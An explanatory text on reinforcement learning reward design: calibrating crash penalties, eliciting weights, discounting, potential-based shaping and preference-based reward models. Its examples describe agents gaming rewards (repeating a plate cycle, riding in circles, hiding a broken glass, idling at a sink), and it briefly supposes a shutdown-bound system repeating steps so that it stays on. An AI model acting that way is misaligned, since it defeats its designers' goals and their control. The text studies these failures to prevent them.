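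To get the distances, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into successful trips per crash. For the crowd, the indifference point is 96.17%, or about 25 successful trips for every crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so 25 trips plus half a trip for the crash come to 1.02 km.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. This comparison uses police-reported crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017), which found that drivers of that age crash most often per mile. It also assumes that being over the legal alcohol limit multiplies the risk by 37. On those figures, a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision and a sober one roughly 75,000 km. American society allows sober teenagers to drive but not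 drunk ones, so the highest crash rate it will accept probably lies between the two.

The distances are rough, because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers. One of the seven failures came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. But the gap is far too large for different assumptions to close.

The researchers may have set the crash penalty so low for a practical reason. If the penalty is very high, a car that still drives badly may learn that staying still is the best policy, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or keep the penalty low early in training and raise it to its true value as the car improves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers on self-driving cars still give too little attention to reward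 design, including how to combine conflicting objectives.

### Narrowing down the weights with questions

A designer can work out the weights from people's answers instead of guessing weights and checking them, as in the third step of Shi and Knox's procedure. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the designer keeps asking questions until the remaining ones are close enough together.

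For the kitchen, keep an item in place at 1 point. The unknowns are b, the penalty for a broken item, and m, the cost of a minute. Suppose the designer is confident that b is between 0 and 10 and m between 0 and 0.1. On a graph with b along the bottom and m up the side, the possible weights fill a rectangle. Each question draws a straight line across it, and the answer shows which side to keep. The designer describes two evenings that are identical except for the differences in the question:

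| Would you rather... | Answer | What it implies | Share of the rectangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait 100 more minutes or lose a jar? | wait | b > 100m | 50% |
| find seven items left out or lose a jar? | seven left out | b > 7 | 26% |
| wait 25 more minutes or find one item left out? | wait | m < 0.04 | 12% |

After three answers, b is between 7 and 10 and m is between 0 and 0.04. The middle of that region is b = 8.5 and m = 0.02, so the original weight on each minute was reasonable but the penalty of 5 was too low.

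The fast mode scores higher than the careful mode under some of the remaining weights and lower under others. At b = 8.5 and m = 0.02 it gains 0.6 and loses 0.85, but at b = 7 and m = 0.03 it gains 0.9 and loses 0.7. The designer can settle this by asking whether the household would rather have ten evenings each run 30 minutes longer or lose one jar over those ten evenings. If the household prefers the longer evenings, b is greater than 300m, and the careful mode scores higher under every pair of weights that remains.

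Shi and Knox do the same with any number of weights. They calculate a centre of the remaining region, choose a cut through it, and then invent two trajectories whose difference matches the cut. They can round the numbers to make the question easier to answer. If each answer removes half the region, ten answers leave about a thousandth of it. The number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of weights, and each extra digit of precision adds a fixed number of questions per weight.

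Because every cut passes through the remaining region, neither answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that mistakes go unnoticed. If a tired resident gives the wrong answer to the first question, the right weights are permanently ruled out, and no later answer will reveal the error. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also treats each preference as a cut, but allows for false preferences. A simple precaution is to ask a few of the early questions again in different words.

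Complaints still need a weight. If a resident complains about a broken jar, the robot would be penalized twice for the same accident. Knox and colleagues treat such overlap as a warning sign, and give the example of a car penalized for both collisions and repairs. The designer can count only complaints about other matters, such as the smell of bleach, and ask how many items left out would be as bad as one of those complaints. If the answer is four, each complaint gets a penalty of 4.

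### Scoring weights against people's choices

A designer who already has some weights may want to know how well they match a person's judgment. Muslimani and colleagues measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person says which they prefer in a number of pairs of trajectories or gambles, and the designer calculates which of each pair has the higher expected return. The coefficient is

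(P - Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and -1 means every preference is reversed. The designer doesn't need to train anything or know the correct reward function.

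For the car, the options are arriving, the 90% gamble, staying parked and crashing. The reward function ranks them in that order. A sensible person would put staying parked above the gamble but otherwise agree. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67. That disagreement is dangerous, but the coefficient gives it the same weight as any other pair. The designer should therefore check which pairs the rankings disagree on, as well as the coefficient.

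In the Lunar Lander study, the running score that six of the eleven practitioners saw, chosen at random, was this coefficient. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Each practitioner saw 15 of these pairs, also chosen at random, and adjusted the weights until satisfied. After every change, all eleven saw the returns of both clips in each pair, so they could check whether the expert's choice scored higher.

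Success rates averaged 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it, a larger difference than chance would usually produce (p = 0.042), but the average of 0.20 is misleading. Muslimani and colleagues report a standard error of 0.20 for the five participants who didn't see the coefficient, which is possible only if one participant's weights worked almost every time and the other four's almost never did. Participants who saw the coefficient rated the task as 30% less demanding, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

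An earlier study also had eleven participants, who only had to choose between finished reward functions for the simulated world with food and water. The coefficient raised the rate at which they chose one that trained a good policy by 41%. Nine of the eleven preferred having the coefficient.

A computer can also adjust the weights to raise a smoothed version of the coefficient. Using the 148 comparisons, it found weights that gave an average success rate of 0.70 in Lunar Lander, about the same as the weights chosen by participants who had seen the score. The game's standard weights reached 1.00, so better weights existed that neither the participants nor the computer found.

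The same researchers fitted weights for driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the standard reward gives overtaking and avoiding collisions a weight of 0.5 each. For a timid style, the fitted weights were 0 for overtaking and 2.4 for avoiding collisions. Drivers trained with these weights collided less and finished further back. For an aggressive style, the weights were 2.7 for overtaking and almost 0 for avoiding collisions. These drivers hit other cars and left the track more often than drivers trained on the standard reward, but did not finish significantly higher.

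Raising a weight doesn't always produce more of what it rewards, because weights determine which results rank higher, but training may not find those results. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how a piece of work proceeds. When correct syntax made up 60% of the reward, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis. According to the study, the lopsided weights made the reward less informative and training less stable. The weights partly steered a Qwen model but did not steer a Llama model.

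### When nobody can state the trade-off

Some households can't answer the questions at all. In *Tiered Reward Functions*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) point out that there is no universal answer to whether a 5% better chance of reaching a goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. With their method, the designer only has to sort situations into tiers from worst to best. If there are three tiers, they are obstacles, background and goals, and a run ends when the agent reaches an obstacle or a goal.

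Some comparisons are easy even without exchange rates. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a real difference somewhere. A policy that no other policy dominates is called Pareto-optimal. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy under a reward function is always Pareto-optimal if

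obstacle reward < background reward / (1 - γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the return from staying in the background forever. The goal has to be better than that, and the obstacle worse.

In the kitchen example, a breakage ends the evening, the discount factor is 0.99, and each step of unfinished work gives a reward of -0.01. A robot that worked forever would get a return of -1. Rewards of -2 for a breakage and 0 for a clear kitchen satisfy the rule. With a reward of -0.5 for a breakage, the three rewards are still in the right order, but the rule fails because a robot with more than about 70 steps of work left would get a higher return by smashing a glass at once to end the evening.

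This mistake is easy to make. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid with lava and a goal, always giving lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest. In 90.5% of the sets, the best policy under the rewards was dominated by another policy.

Tiers don't remove the trade-off, however. Penalties of -2 and -2,000 for a breakage both satisfy the rule, but the second can make the robot far more cautious. The method guarantees a policy that no other policy beats in every respect, but which such policy the robot learns depends on the numbers the designer happened to pick. The method also can't distinguish one broken glass from three, because the evening ends when the first glass breaks. It suits a designer who would accept any sensible compromise but wants to rule out absurd ones.

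### Discounting as a hidden weight

The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it changes the exchange rates between outcomes that happen at different times. A robot that takes ten steps a second with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward 23 seconds away only 10% of its value, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 229 times is about 0.1. Knox recommends working out this time for every discount factor:

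| Discount factor | Time until a reward keeps 10% of its value, at ten steps a second |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds |

The kitchen weights set a penalty of 0.02 for each minute. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, putting an item away one minute later reduces its value from 1 to about 0.002. That loss is about 50 times the penalty the designer intended.

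Discounting can make the robot careless. Suppose it can grab a glass quickly, with a 5% chance of breaking it, or take ten more seconds and be sure not to. With the original penalty of 5 for a break, the quick grab is worth 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70. Without discounting, the careful grab is worth 0.997, which is 1 minus about 0.003 for the extra time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the careful grab is worth only 0.37, so the robot chooses the quick one.

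The effect is worse if the robot receives the penalty only when a resident discovers the breakage the next morning. Ten hours is 360,000 steps, and 0.99 raised to that power has more than 1,500 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. No practical penalty could make up for this. Discounting gives the robot another reason to hide a broken glass. If a resident sees the breakage within a second, the penalty of 5 counts as about 4.5, but if nobody finds the glass until morning, it counts as almost nothing. Keeping 90% of the penalty's value overnight would require a discount factor of about 0.9999997.

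The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of each time step. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used 0.99 or probably did, but their steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. A reward falls to 10% of its value after about 7.6 seconds with the shortest steps and 7.6 minutes with the longest. Another paper used 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a crash more than about two seconds away had less than a tenth of its full weight.

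### When to leave discounting out

Knox advises against discounting any task that has a definite end. People don't judge outcomes by reducing their value at a constant rate per step, and an undiscounted return is easier to understand. If the household wants the kitchen back sooner, the penalty per minute already accounts for that, and residents can discuss it. An evening's work has a definite end, which the designer should set after the morning check, not when the robot goes back to its charger, so that the return includes anything the residents find at breakfast.

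When a robot works around the clock, its task has no natural end, and its total reward could grow forever. Discounting keeps the total finite, and Knox accepts it as a seemingly necessary evil for such tasks. But if a learner can't represent every policy, discounting may leave it with no single policy that is best from every starting point. Dividing the work into days avoids this problem, as long as little that matters carries over from one day to the next.

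Many learning algorithms need some discounting to learn reliably, even when the task has none. Knox therefore distinguishes the discount factor that belongs to the task from the one the algorithm uses. The designer uses the task's factor to calculate the return when comparing finished policies. The algorithm's factor, usually no higher than 0.99, makes learning more stable but moves it further from the real goal.

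For the kitchen robot, the designer can reduce the effect of discounting by making steps longer. If each step covers the handling of one item, the evening has 20 steps, and a factor of 0.99 preserves 82% of a reward over that time. A penalty of 8.5 that arrives 20 steps after the accident still counts as about 7. If the robot learns from recordings after the morning check, the designer can also find the moment when the glass broke and enter the penalty there. In either case, the designer can train with two or three different discount factors and keep the policy with the highest undiscounted return.

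## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A reward function can rank every evening correctly and still give the robot nothing to learn from. Suppose the household cares only about a completely clear kitchen, so the robot gets 1 if all 20 items are in place and 0 otherwise. Even if an untrained robot had a 50% chance of putting each item away properly, it would clear all 20 only about once in a million evenings, or once in 2,900 years. On every other evening the return is 0, whether the robot put away 19 items or none, so the return doesn't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

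Rewards this rare are known as sparse rewards. Chess has a milder version of the problem. An untrained program that plays against itself gets some decisive games from the start, but one that plays only against Stockfish would lose every game and learn nothing, because its reward would always be -1. Even a decisive game gives the algorithm only one number for dozens of moves, so it needs many games to work out which moves mattered.

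Sutton and Barto describe a simulated glider that had to learn to climb in rising air. Its designers first rewarded it at the end of each 150-step flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but the glider failed to learn. They tried other rewards, and the best was a weighted sum of the wind's upward speed and acceleration at every step. With this reward, the glider learned in a few hundred flights.

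A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress, added to speed up learning and not because progress is itself the goal. The glider's shaping reward worked well, but many others have led agents away from the goal.

### Rewarding captures in chess

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning. If the agent also received a bonus for taking pieces, which is the obvious shaping reward for chess, it might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game.

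Chess players usually count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Suppose the designer keeps the rewards of +1, 0 and -1 for the result and adds 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material the agent captures:

| Game | Captures | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checkmate, nothing captured | 0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Takes a queen and a rook, then draws | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
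| Takes a queen, two rooks and a knight, then loses | 2.2 | -1 | 1.2 |

The agent has no reason to seek the draw, since taking the queen and rook and then winning would return 2.4. But it will pass up a checkmate to capture more pieces, and a loss with enough captures returns more than a quick win.

A smaller bonus reduces the problem without removing it. At 0.01 per pawn's worth, the opponent's whole starting army adds up to only 0.39, so capturing those pieces can't make up for drawing a won game. But capturing the queen and a rook still earns 0.14, so the agent would go after them even if doing so turned one win in ten into a draw, which would lower its average reward by only 0.10. Subtracting the agent's own losses from the bonus is fairer, but at 0.1 per pawn's worth, an agent that draws while a queen and a rook ahead still finishes with 1.4.

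### Taking the bonus back

Ng, Harada and Russell found a general solution in 1999, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains step by step. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to the next situation s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

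where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, this is simply the change in potential, so the agent gains when things improve and loses the same amount when they get worse again.

To see why this leaves the goal alone, take a game that goes from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to its end at s₃. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀)

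Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) - Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only -Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This is the harmless kind of change described earlier, a constant added once per game.

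For chess, the potential can be 0.1 times the agent's material minus the opponent's, and 0 once the game is over. The two sides start level, so Φ(s₀) is also 0. If the agent loses no pieces of its own, the totals are now:

| Game | Shaping before the last move | Shaping on the last move | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checkmate, nothing captured | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Takes a queen and a rook, then draws | +1.4 | -1.4 | 0 | 0 |
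| Takes a queen and a rook, then wins | +1.4 | -1.4 | +1 | 1 |
| Takes a queen, two rooks and a knight, then loses | +2.2 | -2.2 | -1 | -1 |

Every return now equals the result of the game, but the agent still gets an immediate reward for taking a queen. In the third game, the mating move has a reward of 1 - 1.4 = -0.4. This negative reward doesn't discourage the agent from winning, because every other way of ending the game also subtracts the 1.4.

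The cancellation depends on a few conditions that a designer can break by accident. The potential must depend only on the current state, so the state must record any history the potential uses. Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an ending, or an agent could keep its 1.4 by playing forever. The laws of chess guarantee an ending, but if a training program cuts off a game at 300 plies without resetting the potential to 0, the agent keeps the bonus and is rewarded for stalling while ahead.

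The shaping reward also has to use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses 0.99 per move but the designer calculates the plain change in potential. The agent then gets 0.01 × Φ(s′) more on every move than it would under the correct formula. An agent that is a queen and a rook ahead gets an extra 0.014 for each move it delays the end of the game.

Klassen's slides prove the result from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the value of the situations that can follow it. Shaping lowers the value of every policy in a situation s by exactly Φ(s), so near-best policies stay near-best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the original theorem by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

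### Choosing a potential

The theorem guarantees that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will learn it faster. A potential that increased when the agent lost pieces would make that policy harder to find.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a situation is its true value, the expected return from there under the best policy. With that potential, the best move in any situation has an average reward of 0 and every mistake has a negative average reward, so the agent can learn of its mistakes before the game ends. A designer who knew the true values exactly wouldn't need to train an agent, but even a rough estimate can help.

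In one of Klassen's examples, an agent has to cross a grid to the opposite corner. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step costs 1. The potential is minus a rough estimate of the steps left, calculated as the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Another agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five stages. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential is about -36 at the start and -12 after three flags, so each flag brings a shaping reward of about 8. A kitchen robot could use the same method, with minus the estimated minutes of work left as its potential.

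Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward alone and put the same hint in the agent's starting estimates. Many learning algorithms estimate the return the agent can expect after each action, and the designer can start these estimates at a sensible guess instead of 0. This is often equivalent to adding shaping rewards. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose starting estimates include the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is therefore only an initial guess, which experience gradually overwrites. Sutton and Barto add that such a guess doesn't always speed up learning.

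### Putting away the same plate

The kitchen task has a loophole that chess lacks, because the robot can undo its progress at any time and earn the same reward again. Suppose the designer gives +1 each time the robot puts an item away and keeps the penalty of 0.02 a minute. Clearing all 20 items in an hour still returns 18.8. But a robot that takes one plate out of the cupboard and puts it back once a minute gains 0.98 a minute. Its total passes 18.8 in about 20 minutes and keeps growing for as long as it repeats the cycle.

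If the potential is the number of items in place, taking the plate out gives a reward of -1 and putting it back gives +1. These cancel, so the robot is left with only the penalty for the wasted minute.

A chess agent has to give back its bonus for being a queen ahead when the game ends, because being a queen ahead isn't the goal of chess. But items in place are part of what the household wants, and the original reward already gave the robot 1 for each of them at bedtime. On the last step, this reward and the return of the potential cancel out. The robot therefore receives +1 whenever an item goes into place and -1 whenever it comes out. This spreads the original reward over the evening while keeping the total exactly what the household's weights gave before.

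In practice, agents have found loopholes like the one with the plate. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step earns -1 and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of 1, so a cyclist who keeps repeating them eventually collects more than the 100 for arriving. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back cancels the bonus and the two steps total -2, as they would with no bonus at all.

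When rewards are sparse, some designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which can cause similar trouble. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent gives up the real task to stay near something random, because random events always look new. A kitchen robot with this bonus might watch a tumble dryer instead of doing its work. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one such agent sought out danger, a habit that researchers called "dancing with skulls". The paper proposes a form of shaping that keeps the bonus from changing which policy is best.

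### When a means becomes an end

An agent can exploit a shaping reward by going in circles or by stopping partway to the goal and staying there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for being in a promising situation can produce the worst possible behaviour.

They consider tasks that never end, so they judge a policy by its average reward per step. The value V of a situation is the total amount by which rewards from then on are expected to exceed the best achievable average, if the agent follows the best policy. A situation can have a low reward and a high value, like standing at a sink full of dishes that are nearly done. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if

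c × r̂ + k = (1 - β) × r + β × V

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale. The degree of conflation is β, so at β = 0.1 the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value.

Using a value function V as the reward differs from using it as the potential in shaping. With shaping, the agent gains reward when V rises and loses it when V falls. If V is itself the reward, the agent is rewarded again on every step it spends in a valuable situation. A designer can conflate reward and value in this way when writing the reward by hand or when learning it from people's choices.

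Their example has three situations, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. In each, the agent can choose "move" or "stay". Here it is as a kitchen robot that washes up after every meal, with a true reward of 20 for finishing and a 1-in-50 chance per step of leaving the common state:

| Situation | True reward | Proxy reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
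| Waiting for dishes (common state) | 0 | 0 | "Move" reaches the sink with a chance of 1 in 50; otherwise the robot keeps waiting |
| At the sink, tap running (instrumental goal) | -1 | 1 | "Move" finishes the job; "stay" keeps the tap running |
| Dishes done (terminal goal) | 20 | 20 | The robot goes back to waiting |

The proxy's only mistake is at the sink, where the designer gave the robot 1 instead of -1 to encourage it. A robot that always moves waits 50 steps on average, then spends one step at the sink and one at the finish before starting again, so a cycle averages 52 steps.

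| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/52 = 0.37 | 21/52 = 0.40 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the sink | -1 | 1 |

The best policy under the proxy is to stand at the sink with the tap running forever, which is the worst policy for the household. Finishing the dishes earns 20, but the robot has to spend 51 steps away from the sink, where it would have earned 1 per step. Any proxy reward above 20/51, or about 0.39, per step at the sink has the same effect.

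By Marklund and colleagues' definition, this proxy has a degree of conflation of about 0.10. The sink's value is about 18 points higher than that of waiting, so even a small fraction of that difference outweighs the true reward of -1. The robot gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.07.

Their theorem shows that this happens however small the conflation is. Suppose β never falls below some fixed positive number. If the reward at the terminal goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of -1. When β is at least 0.1, the proof guarantees this for a chance below 1 in 30 and a reward above 900. In the kitchen example, the robot can get stuck with a reward far below 900.

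The result shows that an agent rewarded for situations people value does not necessarily do the task as a person would, contrary to a natural defence of such rewards.

### Which tasks are this sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

- some situations have a high reward, but the agent can't return to them often
- other situations have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average

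Changing the kitchen example shows why both matter. If dishes arrived more often than once every 19 steps on average, finishing them would earn more than staying at the sink, and the proxy would do no harm. If the tap shut off automatically after one step, forcing the robot to move on, the robot would collect the extra reward once per cycle and still finish the dishes. If standing at the sink did no harm, a stuck robot would be useless but would leave things no worse than if it had never started.

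An agent can't collect the bonus for captures in chess forever, because the opponent runs out of pieces. Giving the agent 0.1 on every move for each pawn's worth of material it is ahead would be much more dangerous. An agent ahead by a queen and a rook would gain 1.4 per move, more than the reward for checkmate, and would put off winning for as long as the rules allowed.

Marklund and colleagues describe an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one treatment, a patient resists the urge to wash their hands, at first for a minute and later for much longer. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist can cure each patient only once, but it can ask for one-minute pauses indefinitely. If the proxy rewards each short pause, the policy that earns the most reward may never move on to longer ones. Similarly, a system that is supposed to shut itself down, but is rewarded for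 each step towards shutdown, has a reason to keep repeating those steps and stay on.

These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the example with three situations. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real rewards. It is still worth checking for the two properties before adding a bonus, because this takes only a few minutes. A household robot's task often has both, since a kitchen can be finished only once per meal but many of the steps toward that can be repeated.

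### When a different reward works better

So far, the safest policy seems to be never to let an intermediate reward change what the agent is trying to do, but there is good evidence against making this an absolute rule. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward function and asked which reward function would lead a particular agent to achieve most of the goal.

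F(h) is the designer's score for everything that happens in the agent's lifetime h. The optimal reward function is the reward function r that gives the highest average F(h) when the agent learns from r. The candidates include the designer's own score, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse on average than that score. The experiments tested how much better it could do.

In one experiment, the agent searched for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, but it planned as if it could see everything that mattered, so it expected to find worms where it had found them before.

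The alternative reward had two parts, one for eating and one for variety. The variety part was 1 - 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earned 0.5, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own goal | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
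| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With a reward only for eating, the agent got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. With the best reward function, which put nearly seven times as much weight on variety as on eating, the agent searched the corridors systematically.

In the other experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones favoured opening a box as well as eating, and the agent learned to run between the two boxes instead of waiting beside one for it to close and refill. Some other reward functions led the agent to open boxes even more often but eat less, because it didn't stop for the food. This is the same failure as the chess agent that hunts pieces. The researchers avoided it only because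 they scored every reward function by how much food the agent ate.

Potential-based shaping could not have produced these gains. It leaves the best policy unchanged, and the worm-hunting agent planned too poorly to find food with the policy that was best under the eating reward. It needed a lasting incentive to explore. In one version of the box experiment, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues argue that a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its influence had lasted until the food arrived.

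### The agent's limits decide

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested when it helps to give an agent a reward different from the designer's. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that didn't plan at all moved at random under any reward. One that planned eight or more steps ahead could always foresee reaching the worm, and the designer's reward was the best possible. A different reward helped only at planning depths between these, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's.

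The gains sometimes carried over to other environments. In another experiment, the agent couldn't tell two squares of a dark room apart and kept trying to cross it. A penalty for going where its predictions had been wrong, along with a bonus for trying new actions, raised its average from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best possible route around the room would yield. The same reward also helped on a map with a powerful fan instead of a dark room. The agent averaged 0.078 there, compared with 0.034 with the designer's reward and 0.081 with a reward tuned to that map.

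These findings are consistent with Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which is about an agent that fully maximises the proxy. The robot at the sink shows how both can be true. Suppose one robot considers only the reward on its next step, while another plans at least two steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step:

| Robot | Average true reward when it uses the true reward | Average true reward when it uses the proxy |
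|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 0 | 0.37 |
| Looks two or more steps ahead | 0.37 | -1 |

The mistake in the proxy reward helps the short-sighted robot but keeps the robot that looks two steps ahead from finishing. With the true reward, the short-sighted robot never goes to the sink, because it can foresee only the penalty of 1. The proxy gets it there, and it then finishes because the 20 for finishing is only one step away and is more than the 1 for staying. The robot that looks two steps ahead would finish without the proxy. Under the proxy, it sees that it can collect 1 now and still finish on the next step, for a total of 21 instead of 20. It makes the same plan on every step, so it never finishes.

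A reward that differs from the goal therefore corrects for one agent's weaknesses, and the designer has to choose it by measuring what that agent achieves on the real goal. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) presents an algorithm that continues this search while the agent works. It starts with the designer's reward and keeps adjusting the agent's reward in whatever direction seems to improve the designer's result. The algorithm still needs the designer's reward at every step to measure improvement.

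For the kitchen robot, the designer can start with the household's weights and a potential that tracks progress, since neither changes the goal. If the robot still fails because it can't plan far enough ahead or see enough, the designer can try an extra reward and keep it only if evenings improve by the household's measure. Whenever the robot gets a better planner, the designer should test it without the extra reward, because the upgrade could lead a robot that used to finish the dishes to stand at the sink all night instead.

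## Learning the reward from judgments

Some of what a household wants is easy to recognise but hard to measure. Ann can see at once which of two tables the robot has laid better, but she couldn't write a rule that turns a camera image into a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. In its method, which much subsequent work has followed, people watch pairs of short recordings and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The result is a reward model, a model trained on these judgments to output rewards, so nobody has to write the reward function by hand.

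Ann couldn't give every reward herself, because training can take thousands of hours of experience. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied all the rewards.

### From a choice to a reward

The method repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a program cuts short clips from the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says they can't tell. The program discards pairs that the person can't compare.
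3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the choices better.
4. A standard learning algorithm trains the agent on the model's rewards.
5. The program cuts new clips, so people also judge whatever the agent has just learned to do.

Step 3 needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. If R(A) is the sum of the model's rewards over clip A, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

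P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) - R(A)))

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

Suppose the robot is putting away glasses. In clip A it carries one glass to the cupboard, and in clip B it stacks four and carries them together. The reward model has so far learned mainly that moving more items is better:

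| Moment | Clip A, one glass | Clip B, four glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Carrying | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Putting down | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The formula gives clip A a 31% chance of being picked. Ann picks A because the stack wobbled. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to her choice, here -ln(0.31) = 1.17. To reduce the error, the procedure raises A's total and lowers B's by an amount that depends on how far that probability fell short of 1, here 1 - 0.31 = 0.69. If one adjustment moves each total by 0.69, A's total becomes 1.89 and B's becomes 1.31. The predicted chance of Ann's choice rises to 64%, and the error falls to 0.44.

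Ann didn't say which moment she disliked, so the model has to infer it from other pairs, such as one in which the robot carries four glasses safely on a tray. Repeated choices also help determine the size of the gap. If people choose single glasses over stacks three times in four, the best fit puts single glasses 1.1 points ahead, and at nine times in ten it puts them 2.2 points ahead. If people always chose single glasses, the fitted gap would grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence.

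### What a few hours of judging can teach

Most of the judges in 2017 were contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 choices, agents came close to matching ones trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed in seven Atari games with 5,500 choices. One agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because clips of under two seconds from that game are confusing.

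The method is most useful where no reward function exists. The researchers used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores because their comparisons were much more consistent.

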